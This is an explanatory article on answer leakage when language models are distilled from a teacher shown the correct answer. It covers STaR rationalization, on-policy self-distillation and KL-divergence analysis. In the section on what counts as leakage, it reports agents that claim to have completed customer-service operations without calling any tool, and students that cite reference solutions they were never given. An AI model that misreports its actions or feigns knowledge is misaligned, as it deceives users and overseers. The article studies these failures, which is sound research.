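# Answer leakage when a teacher model is shown the correct answer

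## Training a model with answers it will not have later

Answer leakage is a fault in the training of language models. It can arise when developers show one model the correct answer and train a second model on the first model's output. The second model will not have the answer when people use it, but it may pick up habits that make sense only when the answer is already known. For instance, it may state a result before doing any work, or refer to a solution that nobody gave it.

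The teacher is the model that "sees" the answer, meaning that its prompt contains it. The student is the model being trained. Often a single network fills both roles, run once with the answer in its prompt and once without.

### Tokens, prefixes and gold answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. Qwen3, a family of open models used in many experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. The network takes a question and any text that already follows it, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The question plus everything written so far is called the prefix. Each new token becomes part of the prefix for later tokens, so an early choice of words can affect the rest of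 the response.

Training adjusts the network's weights to change the probabilities it gives after the same prefix. For mathematics, the training data usually pair each question with an answer recorded as correct, called the gold answer, gold label or ground truth. The obvious use for a gold answer is to check the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a question without the gold answer in any prompt. A program then compares each final answer with the gold one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

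This works poorly on hard questions. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of this type, scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for its group. If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on a small Qwen3 model in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, and more than half of the batches had no variation in reward within 100 training steps. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle a correct attempt will eventually turn up. The blog post *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* points out that waiting for one is impractical on hard problems.

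A single reward at the end also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If a solution goes wrong in its fourth line, the three good lines before it get the same low reward as the mistake.

Putting the answer in a prompt helps with both problems. A model that could not solve a question can often write a correct solution once it has the answer, and its token probabilities shift in ways that point to particular steps. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) named the general setting "learning using privileged information", in which a teacher supplies explanations, comments or comparisons during training that the learner will not have afterwards. Gavrilov (2012) repeats one of their examples in *SVM+*, where a program must predict the outcome of a treatment after a year from the patient's present symptoms, but during training also gets the symptoms at three months.

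For language models, privileged information may be a gold answer, a worked solution, an error message or a list of grading criteria. It can substantially improve the student's accuracy. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment on teaching a model new facts, in which the student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher had both a source article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher had only the article.

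### Training text written with the answer in view

The older way to use a gold answer is to show it to a teacher, have the teacher write a solution, and then train the student on that text. The best-known version of this method is *STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The model was given a question and a few worked examples, and wrote a rationale (a step-by-step explanation) followed by an answer. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the gold answer.

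For questions the model got wrong, "STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and requested a new rationale, a step called rationalization. One example question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the only task left is to write an argument for that choice. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the original model on the question and the rationale, as though the model had needed no help. The improved model wrote the next round of rationales, and the loop continued until accuracy stopped rising.

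On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loop reached 68.8% accuracy without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On grade-school word problems, accuracy was barely higher with rationalization (10.7%) than without it (10.1%). Rationalization had added only 0.5% of the training questions there, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA, so the word problems are a weak test of its effect.

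An ordinary rationale $r$ for a question $x$ comes from $p(r \mid x)$, while a rationalized one comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the gold answer. In use, the student has only $x$. Zelikman and colleagues thought, with some reason, that the second distribution might be a better place to search for good rationales. But they also found rationales that reached the right answer by bad arguments. A common argument was that the answer must have a certain property and this option has it, so this option is the answer, with no explanation of why the option has the property. They did not attribute such arguments specifically to showing the model the answer. A filter that checks only final answers lets all of these rationales through, which matters for later work.

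SCORE, a method Xu describes, follows the same plan. A small model writes critiques of its own wrong solutions with a correct solution in its prompt, and the developers delete the correct solution before training. SCORE belongs to a broader family of methods called context distillation, in which a model writes training material with extra text in its prompt and is then trained on that material without the extra text.

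All of this is off-policy training, meaning that the student learns from text it did not write. It is trained to continue prefixes written by a well-informed author, but in use it must continue its own, and a single mistake may produce a prefix unlike any it saw in training.

### Token scores from a teacher with the answer

On-policy training uses text that the student generated. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a larger teacher model provides next-token probabilities at every position of the student's response. Teacher and student have the same prompt, an arrangement that *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls information-symmetric. In January 2026, two groups separately dropped the larger model and used the student's own network as the teacher, adding privileged information to the teacher's prompt. Zhao and colleagues called their version on-policy self-distillation,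 or OPSD.

In one OPSD step on a toy question, the student's prompt is "Problem: What is 3 × 4? Answer:". The teacher's prompt has the same problem, then a reference solution, "3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12", then an instruction to study the solution and solve the problem from scratch. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, also uses 3 × 4 as its example.

The student writes a response, say "Adding 3 four times gives 12." The teacher writes nothing. The software passes the student's response through the network a second time, now placed after the teacher's prompt, and records the probabilities that the network gives for the next token at each position. It can do this for all positions at once. Suppose that just after "Adding 3 four times gives" the two distributions are these (the numbers are invented, and the table treats all the unlikely tokens as one):

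| Next token | Student | Teacher | Student minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| anything else | 0.15 | 0.04 | +0.11 |

The gap between them is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree, and it comes in two directions. Forward KL takes the average using the teacher's probabilities:

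$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions. Reverse KL takes the average using the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

With natural logarithms, the table gives a forward KL of about 0.23 and a reverse KL of about 0.31. OPSD computes the forward version at every position and averages over the response:

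$$\mathcal{L}(x, y^*) = \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)$$

The question is $x$, the privileged solution is $y^*$, the student's response is $\hat y$, and $\hat y_{<n}$ is the part of the response before position $n$. The loss for a training step is the average of this quantity over a batch of questions.

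The last column of the table gives the direction of the update. For forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for a token is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. Training therefore raises the score for "12" and lowers the others. This happens whether the student then writes 12 or 9, because the sampled token only determines the prefix for the next comparison. Only the student's weights change. Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher frozen at the model's initial weights.

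The teacher's probability of 0.90 for "12" comes partly from the arithmetic in the prefix, which is also in the student's input, and partly from the solution in the teacher's prompt. The loss has no term that separates the two.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most where several continuations are good. Suppose the teacher gives the openings "Adding" and "Doubling" a probability of 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL is then about 1.61 and reverse KL about 0.64. As the student's probability for "Doubling" shrinks towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, but reverse KL never passes 0.69. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover every continuation to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL allows it to settle on one. This holds regardless of who wrote the prefix. Ordinary training on a teacher's text also minimises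 a forward KL, but with prefixes the teacher wrote.

Zhao and colleagues tried both forward and reverse KL with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After 50 steps, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.9% with forward KL and to 37.5% with reverse KL. After 100 steps, it was 41.1% with forward KL and 35.0% with reverse KL. The AIME has only thirty questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence, though making twelve attempts per question helps somewhat. The *Overview* post lists OPSD among the reverse-KL methods, but the OPSD paper's main experiments use forward KL. The paper also tests a variant with a reverse-KL signal on the sampled tokens alone.

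They also capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss so that words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so" would not dominate it. The gap between teacher and student was much larger for these words than for mathematical terms, averaging 0.85 against 0.14 in the smallest model under the settings they adopted. Without the cap, performance could collapse.

The method is appealing because it uses few tokens. OPSD needed one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each. OPSD raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three competitions from 61.8% to a peak of 64.8%, while GRPO peaked at 64.0%. By the final step OPSD had fallen to 63.4%, so the two methods are best treated as tied. The saving in computation is also smaller than the token counts suggest. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budget in which an OPSD step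 took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other January method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which is built around feedback from the environment. The student writes a program, the software runs it, and the result goes into the teacher's prompt, for example a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it. The teacher then scores the original attempt token by token, given that error. The basic loss is a reverse KL, but the researchers found training more stable with a symmetric mixture of the two KL directions and a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's. On competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO.

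An error message reveals much less than a solution does. But when another of the student's attempts at the same question has succeeded, SDPO includes that attempt in the teacher's prompt, labelled as a correct solution.

### Where developers use such training

Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works that build on OPSD, up to August 2026. The method was first applied to mathematics, where its failures are best documented. Code was a natural extension because tests and error messages are readily available. The two largest branches are now tool-using agents and models that handle images as well as text. For agents, the privileged information is often the record of a successful run, as in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026).

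Judge models, which grade the output of other models, can learn the same way, with a recorded verdict as the gold answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the STaR loop for judges. When a judge chooses between two verdicts, a guess is right half the time, so filtering on final answers keeps a good deal of poor reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had already noticed this problem with yes-or-no questions. When an answer has no single correct form, the teacher can receive a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric doesn't prescribe how to reach the answer, and Robert and Qader rank it among the less risky kinds of privileged information, though they describe this ranking as only partly supported.

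### What counts as leakage

Answer leakage is any way in which a training signal produced with access to the correct answer teaches the student to act as if it already knew that answer. Authors use the term for rather different things.

Overt leakage, in which the student refers to a source it was not given, is the easiest kind to recognise. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show a response in which an OPSD-trained model works out a statistics problem and then stops because "the reference solution says" something different, although its prompt contained no reference solution. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) counts twelve such phrases, including "according to the hint" and "given answer".

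A student can also reason backward from a known answer without mentioning any source. Asked for 3 × 4, it might begin, "The answer is 12, because 12 divided by 4 is 3." The check is valid, but the student can start with it only if it already has the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, look for responses that state the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. They found that training on text written towards a shown answer harms performance in mathematics and code. They use "answer leakage" more narrowly, to mean showing a model the answer and asking for reasoning that reaches it. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) counts overt references and unearned certainty together.

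Answer-equivalent leakage occurs when the hint given to the teacher determines the answer without stating it, which can happen even when developers try to keep the answer out. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) calls a hint "direct" if it gives the final answer and "equivalent" if it gives a conclusion from which the answer follows without the intended work. For 3 × 4, "The product is a dozen" is equivalent leakage. "Add 3 four times" is a strategy, which the definition allows, though the distinction is small for such a simple question.

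For agents, the whole answer may be a sequence of actions. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports how models behave with such answers in their prompts as hints. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks like putting a pepper shaker on a countertop, models were given a list of the right actions, and between 71% and 89% of the actions they took appeared word for word in that list. In a customer-service setting, one model often said it had completed an operation when it had not called any tool. Of 130 replies with no tool call, 116 quoted an order number or a price from the hint. These models could see the hint, as a teacher would, and a student that imitated the customer-service replies would claim to have done things it had not.

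Memorised question-answer pairs leave no trace in the student's wording. Yang and colleagues argue that a student trained to match an informed teacher may store the link between a particular question and its reference solution in its weights. *Leaky Students* (2026), which studies attacks that try to detect whether a given record was in a student's training data, notes that the reference answer influences the student only through the teacher's probabilities, since the loss does not directly reward reproducing the answer. A student that memorised would do well on its training questions but would not improve on new ones.

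Data contamination is a separate problem that is easily confused with answer leakage. It occurs when test questions, or paraphrases or translations of them, appear in the training data, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes. Answer leakage depends on what was in the teacher's prompt when it produced the training signal, so it can occur even when the training and test data don't overlap. Both problems can affect a result when a memorised training question reappears in a test, and the student's high score is then not evidence of its reasoning ability. Evaluations in this field are exposed to contamination even without answer leakage. Robert and Qader cite evidence that some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME problem statements from memory.

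## What a student can learn from a teacher that sees the answer

Two questions can look alike to the student and still have different answers. A teacher with the answers in its prompt will predict different tokens for them, but the student has no basis for doing so. The student therefore cannot match the teacher exactly, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which compromise it reaches.

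Suppose the next token must be A or B, and one of them is correct. The teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The student has only partial evidence, and among the questions it can't distinguish from this one, A is correct 70% of the time.

### The marginal teacher

Write $h$ for everything in the student's context, meaning the question and the prefix, and $z$ for the privileged information. The marginal teacher is the average of the teacher's predictions over everything $z$ might be, given $h$:

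$$\bar p_T(v \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, p_T(v \mid h, z)$$

In the example, it gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

Yang and colleagues prove that the forward-KL loss, averaged over $z$, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(\cdot \mid h,z)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid h))\big] = I(V;Z \mid h) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The term $I(V;Z \mid h)$ is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the privileged information. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on $z$ once $h$ is known. The proof inserts the marginal teacher into the logarithm:

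$$\log\frac{p_T(v \mid h,z)}{p_S(v \mid h)} = \log\frac{p_T(v \mid h,z)}{\bar p_T(v \mid h)} + \log\frac{\bar p_T(v \mid h)}{p_S(v \mid h)}$$

We now average the sum over $z$ and over the teacher's tokens. The first logarithm averages to the mutual information, by definition. The second doesn't contain $z$, so averaging over $z$ replaces the teacher's distribution with the marginal one, which leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T \,\|\, p_S)$.

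Only that last term depends on the student. It is zero when the student matches the marginal teacher and positive otherwise, so the best student gives A a probability of about 0.70. The remaining loss is the mutual information, which equals the entropy (average uncertainty) of the marginal teacher minus that of the informed teacher, 0.886 − 0.081, or about 0.81 bits.

Training cannot remove most of the loss in this example. A student that gives A and B equal probability has a loss of 0.92 bits, and perfect training lowers it only to 0.81 bits. Yang and colleagues use this minimum to explain why the divergence soon stopped falling in their training runs.

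Several groups have derived this result independently. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove the same identity in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) add in *PAST* that the marginal teacher is still the target for a student too small to represent it, and that such a student gets as close to the target as it can.

Yang and colleagues call the objective "ill-posed", which seems too strong. It has a unique optimum, which in the example is very close to the right probability for someone with the student's evidence. Ordinary training on human text also has a loss floor, since no model can predict exactly which word a writer will choose.

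The average over $z$ depends on who wrote the prefix. A student without the privileged information cannot add anything about $z$ to the prefix that was not already in the question. If a teacher with that information writes the prefix, its tokens may reveal the answer.

### The reverse-KL optimum

For reverse KL, the averaged loss is

$$\sum_v p_S(v \mid h)\Big[\log p_S(v \mid h) - \sum_z P(z \mid h)\log p_T(v \mid h,z)\Big]$$

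The inner sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities. Call that mean $g(v)$, and let $c$ be its total over the vocabulary. The loss then equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, g/c) - \log c$, so the best student is the normalised geometric mean:

$$p_S^*(v \mid h) = \frac{1}{c}\prod_z p_T(v \mid h,z)^{P(z \mid h)}$$

In the example, $g(A)$ is 0.99^0.7 × 0.01^0.3, about 0.249, and $g(B)$ is 0.01^0.7 × 0.99^0.3, about 0.040. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.86. The remaining loss, $-\log c$, is 1.79 bits. This loss is not a mutual information.

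So the student ends up at 0.86 on evidence worth 0.70. The extra confidence comes from the teacher. The teacher's odds are 99 to 1, and the geometric mean raises them to the power 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, giving about 6.3 to 1. A more confident teacher produces a more confident student, even with the student's evidence held fixed:

| Teacher's probability for the correct token | Student's probability for A, forward KL | Student's probability for A, reverse KL | Forward loss floor, in bits |
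|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The probability of A never exceeds 0.7 with forward KL, but with reverse KL it approaches 1 as the teacher approaches certainty. This is especially worrying when the tokens express the model's confidence.

A geometric mean multiplies probabilities, so one very small factor can nearly eliminate a token, which can also be useful. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains the student towards a geometric mixture of its own distribution and the teacher's. A token that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student therefore gets little weight, whereas an arithmetic mixture would still give it a substantial share.

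*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that a student trained to a forward-KL optimum has higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence. In the example, the teacher's entropy of 0.081 bits plus the remaining divergence of 0.805 bits equals the student's entropy of 0.886 bits. The paper also finds that reverse KL usually lowers the student's entropy below the teacher's, but can raise it above the teacher's when the student is very far from being able to match the teacher. This happens with the A-or-B student, whose entropy at the reverse-KL optimum is 0.58 bits, well above the teacher's 0.08 bits but below the 0.88 bits that its evidence warrants.

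They also show that the two directions give nearly identical updates when the student can reproduce the teacher and starts close to it. Privileged information usually prevents the student from meeting both conditions, so the choice of direction matters more here than in ordinary distillation.

These optima are for the full KL divergence, but OPSD caps each vocabulary entry's contribution to it. Hossain and colleagues found that a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the divergence's positive part. They also prove that capping an entry removes the teacher's upward pull on that token and reverses the direction of its update. The marginal teacher is therefore the target of an idealised, uncapped OPSD, and the capped version may settle elsewhere.

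### When the teacher never needs to search

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, reached the averaging result years earlier. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student trained on an expert's actions learns the expert's policy averaged over whatever the student cannot observe. The paper uses a cross-entropy loss, which differs from forward KL only by the expert's entropy, so it has the same optimum.

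Their lighthouse example shows how poorly a student can do when it learns the average of the teacher's actions. An agent starts in the middle of a line, and its goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the whole line and walks straight to the goal, but the student sees only a few steps in each direction. To the student, the teacher appears to go left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to choose left or right at random at every step until an end comes into view.

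A sensible agent would pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn around if the goal isn't there. If the ends are ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, this takes 19 steps on average. The imitating student takes an average of 91, because it wanders for 81 steps before it first sees an end. Reverse KL doesn't help, since the evidence is evenly balanced and the geometric mean also gives each direction a probability of one half.

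The loss of 72 steps occurs mostly because the student has no way to find out where the goal is. It can't learn one from a teacher that is shown the location and never has to search for it. Miscalibration explains little of the loss, since the student's probabilities fairly reflect where the goal might be.

Weihs and colleagues give another, clearer example with four doors. One always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long, fixed code. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. The teacher can tell which door gives 2 and always opens it, so the student never sees the code entered and can't learn it by imitation. Instead, the student learns to pick one of the three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, when it could have learned the code and earned 1 every time.

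In mathematics, searching probably corresponds to trying a special case, checking a result or abandoning an approach. A teacher with the answer needs these steps less, whichever answer it has, so the marginal teacher also needs them less. Robert and Qader connect the imitation gap to experiments in which privileged information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms.

The gap can also close during a task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks in which the learner's history gradually reveals the hidden information. If the learner can also recover from early mistakes, on-policy imitation eventually matches the expert's average performance, while off-policy imitation struggles to. A derivation can likewise reveal the answer as it proceeds. After "Adding 3 four times gives", the student has nearly everything it needs to predict 12, so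 seeing the answer gives the teacher little advantage.

### How much privileged information to use

If hidden information makes a teacher more accurate but harder to imitate, there may be a best amount of it. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, derive a bound for their method LEAP, in which an expert with privileged information corrects a language-model agent's actions over several rounds of training. For at least one of the resulting students $\pi$,

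$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}J(\pi_E) - K(\pi_E)\,\big(\epsilon + \gamma_N\big)$$

Here $J$ is total expected reward over $T$ steps, and $\pi_E$ is the privileged expert. $K$ is the most that a single action can change the expert's expected reward. The realizability gap $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the expert's choices and those of the best policy that lacks the privileged information, over the worst possible set of visited situations. $\gamma_N$ is the error left after $N$ rounds of training.

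More privileged information raises the expert's reward, but it also widens $\epsilon$. Choudhury and Sodhi therefore define a constrained expert, which stays as close as possible to the privileged one while remaining within a KL distance $\delta$ of an expert without the hidden information. This keeps $\epsilon$ below $\sqrt{2\delta}$. Solving the problem with a penalty weight $\lambda$ gives another geometric mean:

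$$\pi_\delta(a) \;\propto\; \pi_E(a \mid \text{privileged})^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\;\pi_E(a \mid \text{history})^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

(The formula in the LEAP paper leaves out the division by $1+\lambda$, which the problem as they state it requires.)

In the A-or-B example with $\lambda = 1$, this constraint gives a teacher that puts probability 0.94 on A when A is correct and 0.87 on B when B is correct. The forward loss floor falls from 0.81 bits to 0.48 bits, but the optimal student still puts 0.70 on A, so a lower floor doesn't necessarily mean a better student. With reverse KL, however, the less confident teacher makes the student less overconfident.

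Choudhury and Sodhi tested the trade-off in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They wrote five prompts that told GPT-4o to use different amounts of its knowledge of where objects were and which actions were best, then trained a small Llama student on the corrections from each prompt. The student's success rate started at 65.7%. After one round of training, it rose to 73.1% with the most restrictive prompt and 91.0% with the middle one, but fell to 5.2% with the least restrictive.

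The middle expert gave reasons the student could have thought of, such as that kettles are often on stove burners. The least restricted expert chose good actions but justified them with facts only it had. This is strong evidence that letting the expert use everything it knows can be disastrous, but weaker evidence for the bound, which is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't predict where the peak will be. The prompts changed both the expert's actions and its explanations, so the test cannot show which caused the harm.

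### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues construct an extreme case. A response is a string of $T$ bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits.

The teacher's privileged information is the student's complete response, including its last bit. The teacher predicts that bit at every position, whatever it is. If the teacher wrote its own response, it would produce ten identical bits and succeed every time.

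In on-policy training, however, the teacher scores only the student's prefixes. At each position, the student's last bit is still a coin toss that the prefix does not help predict. The marginal teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability everywhere, as the student already does, so exact training does not change the student. Although the teacher's predictions contain a full bit of mutual information at every position, the student cannot use any of it.

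The student could succeed without any hidden information by repeating its first bit. But this teacher predicts the same last bit whatever the first bit was, so it never demonstrates the rule on the student's prefixes. Rewarding correct responses could teach the student the rule, although successes would be rare at first.

The example rules out any general guarantee that a better teacher makes a better student, but it doesn't show that such failures are common, because real gold answers are not coin tosses. Feng and colleagues also prove a positive result. If we measure each change in the teacher's predictions by how much it would raise the student's chance of finishing correctly, with the student writing the rest, the marginal teacher retains the average of these gains. It therefore keeps changes that help on average and loses those that cancel out across different values of $z$.

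One method trains the teacher to produce corrections that the student can use. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 48.4% on three mathematics competitions, against 42.8% for standard OPSD. Showing the teacher the student's complete response without training the teacher gave 43.4%, so the additional information helped little on its own.

In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher's preferences track success by checking whether correct responses received higher teacher scores than incorrect ones. On the 2025 AIME, scores that compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one ranked responses no better than chance. On biology questions, where the teacher was shown the correct answer, the scores separated correct from incorrect responses well, and training improved accuracy. The two tests used different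 models and different kinds of score, so the subject alone may not explain the contrast.

### Whether the question already fixes the answer

An obvious objection to the mutual-information argument is that a question like "What is 3 × 4?" determines its answer. Once $h$ includes the question, the gold answer of 12 is no longer random, so its mutual information with anything is zero. An ideal reasoner would have no loss floor here.

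Yang and colleagues give two replies. The first is that a question can have many valid solutions, so a worked solution remains uncertain even to someone who knows the answer. This is right, but it doesn't cover a teacher that receives only the final answer. Their second reply is that the answer is uncertain to the student, who can't see it or reliably work it out.

In practice, the student's viewpoint does seem to matter most, since a solution helps a model less when it could have found the answer itself. Hossain and colleagues cut off responses partway through and let the model continue with or without the gold solution in its prompt. When the original response had failed, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it, while a four-billion-parameter model did so 67% and 50% of the time. When the original response had succeeded,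 the smaller model scored 99% with the solution and 95% without it.

But under this reply, the floor depends on what the student can work out, so it is no longer fixed. If the student in the A-or-B example gets better at arithmetic, so that its evidence favours A with probability 0.95, the forward floor falls from 0.81 bits to 0.24. Yang and colleagues say that no student, whatever its capacity, can remove the floor, but that holds only if $z$ is still random given everything the student could compute or remember.

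A finite training set usually has one reference solution per question, so a large enough student could memorise every pair and bring the training loss down to zero. Yang and colleagues say that such memorised links lower the student's later loss. But memorising could not take the loss below a truly irreducible floor, so if it does lower the loss, the floor described the student only at one moment in training.

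The loss on the training questions falls whether the student learns to solve a question or just remembers its answer, because either one brings the student closer to the informed teacher.

A large divergence between teacher and student is also not a good measure of hidden information. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the divergence to the prompt template for the model's thinking mode and only 30% to the content of the reference solution. The divergence was smaller on failed responses than on successful ones, although the teacher's advantage was far greater on the failed ones.

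### From sampling noise to leakage

The decomposition describes where the best student ends up, but it doesn't show that training will produce leakage on the way. Since the mutual information doesn't depend on the student's weights, it contributes nothing to the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts those weights). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, on average, OPSD pushes the student only towards the marginal teacher.

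Their explanation for leakage rests on individual updates. Each update uses one reference solution, so its gradient is the average gradient plus a deviation specific to that solution:

$$-\sum_v \bar p_T(v)\,\nabla\log p_S(v)\;-\;\sum_v\big[p_T(v \mid z)-\bar p_T(v)\big]\nabla\log p_S(v)$$

Suppose the student in the example is already at its forward optimum of 0.696. When A is correct, the slope of the loss with respect to A's raw score is 0.696 − 0.99 = −0.294, so training raises the score. When B is correct, the slope is 0.696 − 0.01 = 0.686, so training lowers it. Because A is correct 70% of the time, the two slopes average to zero, although each individual update is nonzero.

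Early in training, the average gradient is large and the student improves. Near the optimum, the average gradient shrinks but the deviations from it do not. Yang and colleagues argue that these deviations then accumulate and lead the student to store links between questions and references. That would fit the early gains and later decline in their experiments.

They don't prove that the deviations accumulate, however. Nearly all neural-network training has deviations that average zero, including ordinary training on text, where each example contains one of many possible next words. Smaller steps and larger batches usually keep them under control. Their formula for the size of the deviations is also incomplete. They acknowledge in their appendix that it leaves out interactions between tokens, and they call it a lower bound, but those interactions can be negative, in which case the true size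 is smaller.

They then derive a "trilemma": when teacher and student share weights, training cannot combine a stable target, continued improvement and freedom from leakage. They are right that a frozen teacher gives a fixed target, which the student eventually reaches, while a teacher that changes with the student gives a moving one. For leakage, however, they again assume that any deviation between individual updates will build up into leaked behaviour.

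At least some leakage has a simpler explanation. Suppose the teacher gives the phrase "the reference solution says" a probability of 0.05 at some point, whichever solution is in its prompt. The marginal teacher, which averages over solutions, also gives it 0.05, and the best possible student will match that. The phrase adds nothing to the mutual information, because its probability doesn't depend on which solution the teacher saw. The average gradient trains the student to produce the phrase even without noise.

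The same goes for skipping checks or announcing a result early, if the teacher does so whichever answer is in its prompt. The average gradient is harmless only if the marginal teacher is good to copy.

If noise causes the leakage, averaging the teacher's predictions over several reference solutions before each update should reduce it, and so should larger batches. If the teacher's general habits cause it, neither change should make much difference, and a fix would have to change how the teacher behaves when it has an answer.

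## How the answer reaches other segments through the shared prefix

One way to limit how a teacher uses the gold answer is to show it the answer for only part of the response. For example, the teacher might write a plan with the gold answer in its prompt, then write the reasoning and final answer with the gold answer removed. The gold answer can still influence the reasoning, because the teacher still has the plan in its context, and the plan depends on the gold answer.

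### How much can pass from one segment to the next

The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, limits what can get through. Call the question $X$, the gold answer $Y$, the plan $U$ and everything after the plan $W$. The network that writes $W$ receives only $X$ and $U$, plus the random numbers it needs for sampling tokens. Therefore

$$I(Y;W \mid X)\;\le\;I(Y;U \mid X)$$

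To prove this, split the information in the whole response into two parts:

$$I(Y;U,W \mid X) = I(Y;U \mid X) + I(Y;W \mid X,U)$$

The last term is zero because, once we know the question and the plan, the rest of the text depends only on chance. So the whole response contains exactly as much information about the answer as the plan does, and $W$, which is part of the response, can't contain more.

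But $W$ can carry just as much information, for instance by repeating what the plan hinted at. Hiding the answer after the plan is written prevents further leakage but doesn't remove what the plan already revealed.

The inequality also doesn't limit how easy the information is to read. The plan "Add 3 four times" already determines the answer, 12, and the reasoning only makes it explicit. A later segment can therefore look more revealing than the plan it came from.

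### A cue that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a judge model must decide which of two responses, A or B, is better. Each is equally likely to be better, and the student can't tell which from the question. The teacher sees the gold verdict while it writes the plan. The plan never states the verdict, but 90% of the time it proposes checking the worse response first, with a line like "First check the arithmetic in response B" when B is worse.

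Without the plan, the verdict is uncertain by 1 bit. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the cue carries about 0.53 bits. The teacher then writes the reasoning without the verdict, checks B first because the plan tells it to, and finds fault with B.

A student trained on these plans with the gold verdicts at the end learns to give 90% probability to the verdict the plan points to, which is correct for the training text. In use, however, the student writes the plan itself without knowing the verdict, so its choice of which response to check first points to the correct verdict only half the time. Its verdict is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, although it still gives 90% probability to the verdict its plan points to.

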